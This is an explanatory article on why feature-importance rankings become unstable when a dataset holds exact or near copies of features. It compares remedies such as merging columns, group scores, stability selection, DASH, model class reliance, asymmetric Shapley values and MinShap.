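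In the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset, which has 569 samples and 30 measurements of cell nuclei, the measurements "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 XGBoost models, their order by importance flipped 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Their average importance scores were also close, at 0.940 and 0.901. A flip rate counts a reversal between two nearly equal scores the same as a reversal between scores of 3 and 0.

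Of the 435 pairs in this dataset, 162 were unstable with XGBoost. Two other boosting libraries, LightGBM and CatBoost, had 183 and 160 unstable pairs. With 20 neural networks, 380 pairs were unstable. To check whether this came from the approximate calculation of Shapley values, Caraker and colleagues repeated the calculation 20 times on a single network, and only 47 pairs were unstable. In a separate comparison using XGBoost, 396 pairs were unstable with permutation importance and 180 with Shapley values, although some of the extra instability may come from the random shuffling that permutation importance uses.

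### Seeds, samples and solvers

The 48% figure mixes sources of variation, because each random seed also produced a different train-test split. When Caraker and colleagues kept the split fixed and varied only the seed, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102. In a separate comparison, 67 pairs were unstable when only the seed changed and 45 when only the training rows changed. XGBoost uses the seed to choose random subsets of rows or features for each tree. With this subsampling turned off and the data fixed, all 50 models gave identical rankings.

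The lasso and ridge regression respond differently to these changes. The table shows whether each change can reverse the order of two copies. Its entries hold if the solver converges, only one thing changes at a time and the copies are adjacent columns, as in the four rows.

| What changes | Lasso, exact copies | Lasso, near-copies | Ridge, exact copies | Ridge, near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
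| Random seed | Only if the solver uses one | No | No | No |
| Sample | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Solver or column order | Yes | No | No | No |

A stability test can miss the kind of instability that matters for a given model. For near-copies, lasso and ridge each have a unique solution, so retraining on the same data with new seeds would give the same ranking every time, but a new sample could reverse it. For exact copies under the lasso, the ranking would stay the same across new samples, and only a change of solver or column order would reveal the instability.

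*Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) sorts the reasons into three kinds: statistical, such as noise and finite samples; structural, such as unobserved variables; and procedural, such as the limits of optimisation algorithms. In both the lasso and ridge regression, reversals in the ranking of nearly identical features have statistical causes. Exact copies are harder to classify. The data don't determine how to divide the weight between them, which resembles a structural cause, and the lasso's division then depends on the solver, which is a procedural cause.

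### Does the theorem only restate its assumption?

If two models disagree, one ranking obviously can't agree with both. Caraker and colleagues concede most of this in an appendix that compares their result with Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Arrow's theorem is much deeper, they write, because it covers rules that take every voter's preferences into account, whereas a stable ranking has to be the same whichever model it describes. They call the general form of their result "a one-line observation, not a theorem".

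People often read one model's ranking as a fact about the data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models. This matters in lending, because US lenders have to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 rejected applicants, 43.2% would get a different main reason depending on the model.

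Each of those reasons may be accurate for the model that produced it. A lender that uses one model and explains only that model's decisions doesn't need a stable ranking. Instability becomes a problem when the lender retrains the model or concludes that income matters more than debt in general. It is harder to establish how often people draw that kind of conclusion. The paper says published studies have treated four unstable pairs in the breast cancer data as having a stable order, but it doesn't name the studies.

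Dishonest analysts can also exploit disagreement between good models. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) proposes a measure of "explanation hackability", the freedom to choose among equally accurate models to support a preferred story about which features matter. The measure is 0 if at least one feature is among the top k in every good model, and 1 if an analyst can support any story. An analyst could choose among the lasso solutions for the four rows to present x1, x2 or w as the most important feature. But w is always in the top two, because the copies x1 and x2 share a weight of 3 and can't both exceed w's weight of 2. The measure would therefore be 0 for k = 2.

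The objection is right that the proof adds almost nothing to its assumption. The theorem's importance depends on whether ordinary training produces models that disagree, and there is good evidence that it does for boosted trees and neural networks. There seems to be no published response to the theorem so far.

### Earlier impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a different result, about methods that are linear and complete, where "complete" means that the scores add up, as the efficiency axiom requires. It shows that for moderately rich classes of models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Shapley values are both linear and complete, so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to summarise this result as a proof that the two properties can't coexist.

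That result is about what scores reveal about a single model, so it would matter even if every training run produced the same model. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) is more relevant to the problem of identical features. It shows that scores for individual features can fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups of features can avoid this.

Fokkema (2023) proves that no single attribution method can always achieve two other aims, robustness and recourse sensitivity. Robustness means that a small change in the input doesn't change the scores much, and recourse sensitivity means that the scores help a person see how to change the model's decision. One way to avoid the conflict is to report a set of attributions instead of one, which resembles giving up completeness.

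The closest earlier work is a 2023 study by Laberge and colleagues, who examined which features good models rank in the same order. They observed that ranking only by this agreement leaves some pairs of features unranked, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge.

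## What can an analyst do about copies?

The simplest remedy is to find copies before fitting the model and merge them into one column. In the four-row example, z then gets a coefficient of 3 and w gets 2, and all six scores compared earlier rank z first. Merging isn't always possible, because the model may already be in use or the features may be only partly correlated. An analyst can instead score the copies together, divide the weight evenly, or report how much the division could vary. None of these remedies can show which copy affects the outcome.

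### Finding copies

An analyst can find exact copies by standardising the columns and checking every pair for columns that are equal or differ only in sign. A table with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly.

Pairwise comparison misses a feature that combines several others. Suppose a table contains ten uncorrelated standardised features and their sum. The sum's correlation with each of the ten is only 1/√10, or about 0.32, so a search for correlations above 0.9 finds no pairs. But the ten features determine the sum exactly, so least squares has no unique solution. Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025), in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, therefore call features highly correlated whenever they are nearly linearly dependent, even if no two are strongly correlated.

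Such a feature can displace a real one. Suppose the second copy of z in the four rows is replaced with t = (z + w)/√2, which has a correlation of 0.71 with both z and w. The coefficients (3, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2.83) on z, w and t both fit perfectly. The second set has the smaller sum of absolute values, 3.83 instead of 5, so a lightly penalised lasso drops w, although w is in the equation that generated y.

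An analyst can detect both kinds of redundancy by centring the columns of the data matrix and computing its rank, which is the largest number of linearly independent columns. The columns x1, x2 and w have rank 2, so one of the three is redundant. Regressing each feature on the others shows which ones are involved, with an R² of 1 for x1 and x2 and 0 for w. Near-copies leave the rank at its maximum but have high variance inflation factors.

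An analyst can also check for copies by reversing the column order and refitting the model. With coordinate descent, the lasso's weight moves to the other copy while the predictions stay the same. This check requires only one extra fit, but it can't detect near-copies, or exact copies when the solver splits the weight equally.

For models that depend on a random seed, Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least five and testing whether the average gap between two features' importance differs from zero. They count a pair as unstable if the average gap is less than 1.96 standard errors. The result depends on how many models are trained. If the average gap is half the gap's standard deviation across models, about 31% of models reverse the order. The average gap is then about 1.1 standard errors with five models, so the pair counts as unstable, but 2.5 with 25 models, so the pair counts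 as stable. The test shows only whether the average order is reliable, and a single model may still reverse it.

### Removing or merging copies

Deleting x2 from the four rows leaves a unique least-squares solution, with coefficients of 3 for z and 2 for w. Replacing x1 and x2 with their average gives the same coefficients. Replacing them with their sum gives the new column a coefficient of 1.5, because it is twice as large. Each of these changes also makes the lasso's solution unique, so it no longer depends on the solver or column order.

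The model fits equally well with either copy, so the analyst can't tell from the data which one to keep. If x1 and x2 come from two sensors, the analyst might keep the cheaper or the more reliable one. Averaging them means paying for both sensors but protects against small independent faults. If one column records a cause and the other its effect, someone who plans to act on the model needs the cause. In a fairness audit, deleting a sensitive column but keeping a harmless-looking copy would leave the same information in the model under a different name.

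With near-copies, the choice can also affect accuracy. *Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) describes a method that keeps the feature in each group most strongly correlated with the outcome. Among near-copies, sampling noise may determine which feature that is. The paper shows that a suitable weighted average of the features predicts better when they are noisy measurements of one hidden quantity. For example, if ten measurements with independent errors each have a correlation of 0.9 with the hidden quantity, their average has a correlation of 0.99.

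### Scoring copies as a group

An analyst can give all the copies a single group score without changing the model. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025) define such a score in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, for models that add up a separate function of each feature, such as linear regression. In each row, they add the contributions of the group's features and take the absolute value of the sum, then average these values over all rows.

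In the four rows, x1 and x2 together score 3 under each of the fits (3, 0, 2), (1.5, 1.5, 2) and (5, −2, 2), and w scores 2. Adding their separate scores would give 7 for the third fit, because it doesn't account for their contributions partly cancelling. Scoring features as a group requires no retraining, and the analyst can choose the groups after fitting the model.

Bosschieter and colleagues also suggest dividing by the score of all features together, as a counterpart to the share of variance explained. This ratio needs care because the shares can add up to more than 100%, even when the features are uncorrelated. The average absolute prediction in the four rows is 3, so z accounts for 100% of the total and w for 67%.

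Other ways of combining scores can make the result depend on the number of copies again. *GRASP* (2026), a method for selecting groups of features in patient data, averages the Shapley importance of a group's members. The pair then scores 1.5 under both (3, 0, 2) and (1.5, 1.5, 2), less than w's 2, and ten copies would score 0.3. *GRASP* sets penalty weights from these scores, giving lighter penalties to groups with higher scores. At its default settings, duplicating z would raise z's share of the penalty weights from 27% to 62%.

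Exact copies form an obvious group, but partly correlated features often don't. Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and so do B and C. The correlation between A and C can then be as low as 0.28. In that case, a rule that links any two features with a correlation above 0.7 puts all three in one group, while a rule that requires every pair in a group to pass 0.7 has to separate B from A or C. With z, w and t, the first rule puts everything in one group and leaves nothing to rank. If the threshold is 0.75 instead, the same rule leaves t on its own, although z and w completely determine t.

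Knowing how the features arose is often a better guide than a threshold. For example, an analyst might group all the measurements from one instrument. Bosschieter and colleagues allow groups to overlap, so B could belong with both A and C. Both groups' scores would then include B's contribution, so adding the scores would count it twice.

### The elastic net

The elastic net combines ridge regression's equal split with the lasso's ability to set coefficients to zero. In the four-row example with both penalties at 0.1, each copy gets 1.381 and w gets 1.727. If y also contained a small term 0.05·z·w and the dataset had a column for that product, the elastic net would give that column a coefficient of zero, while ridge regression would give it 0.045.

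The result no longer depends on the solver, but w still ranks above each copy, so the analyst has to add the copies' coefficients to see how much the model relies on z. The elastic net also keeps both copies or drops both. Zhang and colleagues object that it often leaves several redundant features in the model, making it harder to interpret. The main extra work is choosing two penalties instead of one.

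Zou and Hastie found that using both penalties shrinks the coefficients too much, and proposed multiplying the result by 1 + λ₂. This restores w's coefficient to the lasso's 1.9 but overcorrects for the copies. Each copy gets 1.519, for a total of 3.038, more than the 3 that least squares gives. As λ₂ grows, the total approaches 5.8, because the corrected method increasingly treats the copies as separate sources of information.

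### Stability selection and split votes

Stability selection repeats a feature-selection method on many random halves of the data and keeps the features that the method selects often enough. It is meant to remove features that enter a model by chance, but it can also remove important features that have copies.

In a larger dataset with the same pattern as the four rows, if coordinate descent always updates x1 first, the lasso selects x1 and w in every half and never selects x2. The choice of x1 over x2 is arbitrary, but it looks perfectly stable across repeated fits. If the analyst randomly swaps the two copies before each fit, the lasso selects each of them about half the time. Both copies then miss a threshold of 80% and only w remains, which raises the mean squared error from near zero to about 9. Counted together, the pair would have passed, because every fit included one of them.

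Near-copies split the selections between them without any swapping, because each half of the data has different noise. Faletto and Bien proved this for two equally good measurements of a hidden quantity and a third, weaker feature. As the sample grows and the measurement errors shrink, the lasso tends to add one of the two measurements first, each with probability one half, and then the weaker feature. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) states that selection rates therefore tend to 50% for each of the two better features and 100% for the weaker one.

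Faletto and Bien also simulated 200 rows with ten near-copies of an important hidden quantity, ten weaker features and 80 irrelevant ones. Many of the weaker features had higher selection rates than the near-copies. For most model sizes, stability selection predicted worse than the lasso alone.

Their remedy is to count a vote for a group whenever the lasso selects any of its members. In the four-row pattern, the pair and w both get 100%. The analyst can then replace the pair with a weighted average of its two features. This method needs the groups in advance, so it has the same difficulty with chains as group scores do.

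Zhang and colleagues measure how closely a feature matches some combination of the features selected in each half of the data, without using preset groups. If the lasso selects x1, x2 also gets full credit because it is identical to x1. Their method can return several models, such as one with x1 and w and another with x2 and w.

They illustrate the need for this with breast cancer data. Two models each use two genes and share none, but each gene in one model has a near-copy in the other, with correlations of 0.974 and 0.994. In one of their simulations, with a threshold of 80%, ordinary stability selection kept no features and had a test error of 17.38. Voting by preset groups kept eight features and had an error of 9.20, while their method kept 12 and had an error of 0.32.

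*Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* instead converts the features into uncorrelated columns before running the lasso. This makes selection more stable for near-copies, but exact copies can't be fully converted, because x1, x2 and w contain only two independent columns.

### Averaging over retrained models

An analyst can also average the importance scores of many models. If half the fits are (3, 0, 2) and half are (0, 3, 2), the average Shapley scores in row 1 are 1.5, 1.5 and 2, the same as for (1.5, 1.5, 2). But if the solver returns (3, 0, 2) every time, the average scores in that row are still 3, 0 and 2.

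Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, develop this idea into a method called DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP):

1. Train 200 boosted-tree models with random settings, letting each tree use only 10% to 50% of the features.
2. Keep the models whose accuracy is close to the best.
3. Choose up to 30 that rely on different features.
4. Average their interventional Shapley values.
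5. Check how much the models disagree about each feature.

Stability here is the average rank correlation between the importance rankings from 50 repetitions. The table compares DASH with the usual practice of explaining the best of 30 models, and with averaging 30 models that differ only in their random seeds. In the simulated data, features in the same group have a correlation of 0.9.

| Data | Best single model | Average over seeds | DASH |
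|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Simulated, nonlinear | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California housing | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

Most of DASH's improvement comes from averaging. On the superconductor data, averaging the most accurate models without choosing diverse ones scored 0.976, higher than DASH. DASH helped more in a simulation with chains of overlapping groups, where its stability was 0.976, against 0.897 for the best single model. DASH took about 3.2 times as long as explaining one model, but less time than averaging over seeds.

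Averaging doesn't produce exact ties. With 25 fits chosen at random from (3, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 2), the average score of x1 has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Since 25 is odd, one copy always has the higher average, and in a new set of 25 fits it is equally likely to be the other copy. The analyst still has to decide how small a gap counts as a tie.

The disagreement check can also mislead. It divides the spread of a feature's Shapley values across models by the feature's average importance. Caraker and colleagues treat the rankings of features with high importance and a low ratio as trustworthy. In the breast cancer data, these features include "worst area" and "worst perimeter", but in their other paper the order of the two flipped 48% of the time. Two features with fairly steady scores can still swap places if their scores are close.

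Scores averaged over the 30 models also don't explain any one model. Shapley values are additive, so if all the calculations use the same background data, the averaged scores are exactly the scores of a model that averages the 30 models' predictions. An organisation could deploy that combined model, and the scores would describe it correctly.

### Reporting a range

An analyst can report the range of a feature's importance across good models instead of choosing one division of the weight. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici call this range model class reliance in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. They specify a class of models, keep those whose error is within a chosen margin of a reference model's, and find the lowest and highest permutation importance among them. The ranges below measure permutation importance as a difference in error, not a ratio.

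Suppose the copies' coefficients can't be negative. The first column of ranges covers only perfect fits, and the second covers all fits with a mean squared error of up to 0.1.

| Feature | Perfect fits | Error up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 to 18 | about 0 to 19.9 |
| x2 | 0 to 18 | about 0 to 19.9 |
| x1 and x2, shuffled together | 18 | 16.1 to 19.9 |
| w | 8 | 6.7 to 9.3 |

Each copy's lowest score is about 0, so a good model can leave out either one. But it must include at least one of them, because the pair scores at least 16.1. The pair also scores above w in every good model, which you can't conclude from the ranges for x1 and x2 alone.

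If negative coefficients are allowed, the range for x1 has no upper limit. The coefficients (5, −2, 2) and (103, −100, 2) both fit perfectly, but the first set gives x1 a score of 50 and the second gives it 21,218. Shuffling x1 breaks the cancellation between the copies, so larger opposite coefficients produce larger errors. Limiting the sum of squared coefficients makes the range finite. A limit of 13, the sum for (3, 0, 2), gives 0 to 18 again, while a limit of 33, the sum for (5, −2, 2), gives 0 to 50. The range therefore depends on which models the analyst considers reasonable.

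Fisher, Rudin and Dominici used the method to study COMPAS, a proprietary model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They couldn't inspect the model, so they examined a broad class of models that predicted its scores fairly well. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in those scores. Their conclusion assumes that at least one good model in their class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. The range is easy to compute for linear models, but they describe computing it for neural networks as an open problem.

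### Using causal order

Asymmetric Shapley values use causal knowledge to divide credit between copies. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) drop the symmetry axiom and average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. They use the conditional value function.

If x1 causes x2 in the four rows, three orders remain: x1, x2, w; x1, w, x2; and w, x1, x2. In row 1, x1 adds 3, x2 adds nothing and w adds 2 in each order, so the scores are 3, 0 and 2 for both (3, 0, 2) and (1.5, 1.5, 2). These scores match those from a dataset without x2, so adding the copy no longer changes the ranking.

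The result depends on which copy causes the other and on whether the analyst favours original or immediate causes. If x2 causes x1, the scores become 0, 3 and 2. Frye and colleagues also allow orders that put effects first, which favour immediate causes. If the copies are two sensors measuring the same temperature, neither causes the other, so causal order doesn't separate them and each gets 1.5.

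Asymmetric Shapley values don't require a complete causal model. In census data, Frye and colleagues placed age, sex, native country and race before features such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict several later features. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to assumed causal knowledge a significant limitation. The R package shapr, by Jullum and colleagues, implements the method, but the user has to supply the causal order.

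### Taking the minimum instead of the average

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) replaces the average in the Shapley formula with the minimum, to identify features that remain useful whatever else is known. Like SAGE, it uses predictive accuracy as the payoff. In the four rows, x1 adds nothing when it comes after x2, so it scores 0. x2 scores 0 for the same reason, and w scores 4.

MinShap therefore treats both exact copies as redundant, and an analyst who deleted both would lose z. The analyst can avoid this by removing one copy and recalculating, because the other then scores 9. Zheng and Raskutti acknowledge that the features with positive scores form the smallest sufficient set only under a uniqueness assumption. Copies violate it, because x1 with w and x2 with w are equally small sufficient sets.

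The method also assumes that if a feature adds nothing to some set of features, it adds nothing to any larger set. This fails if the outcome is z·w, because z adds nothing alone and so scores 0, although it is essential once w is known. Zheng and Raskutti derive the assumption from two others: the outcome doesn't cause any feature, and the data contain no accidental independence that hides a causal link.

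In simulations with 3,000 rows and 20 features, some of them correlated, MinShap selected features more accurately than the drop-and-refit method and generally more consistently. It fitted a model at each step of 50 random feature orders, or about 1,000 fits per dataset. On data about 1,599 red wines, it selected the same four features in all five rounds of cross-validation, with almost the same prediction error as drop-and-refit. On California house prices, its shorter list of features predicted less accurately. With random forests, the error was 0.346, compared with 0.320 for drop-and-refit.

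### Choosing a remedy

For a deployed model, it is usually best to report a group score together with each column's interventional score. For the fit (3, 0, 2), the report would give the pair a score of 3 and add that the model takes z only from x1. This matters to whoever maintains the sensors, because a fault in x1 would affect the predictions but a fault in x2 wouldn't. Merging the columns or averaging over retrained models would describe a different model.

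An analyst deciding which features to measure should first delete the whole group of copies and refit the model to see how much worse it predicts. If the group is worth measuring, the analyst can choose which copy to keep based on cost and reliability.

An analyst who wants to learn about the world should report the copies as tied, or list the equivalent models, unless outside knowledge separates them. For example, a known causal order can justify asymmetric Shapley values. Without such knowledge, the analyst needs new data in which x1 and x2 differ to tell the copies apart, ideally from an experiment that changes one and leaves the other alone. The elastic net and DASH would give the copies equal or nearly equal scores even if only one of them affected the outcome.
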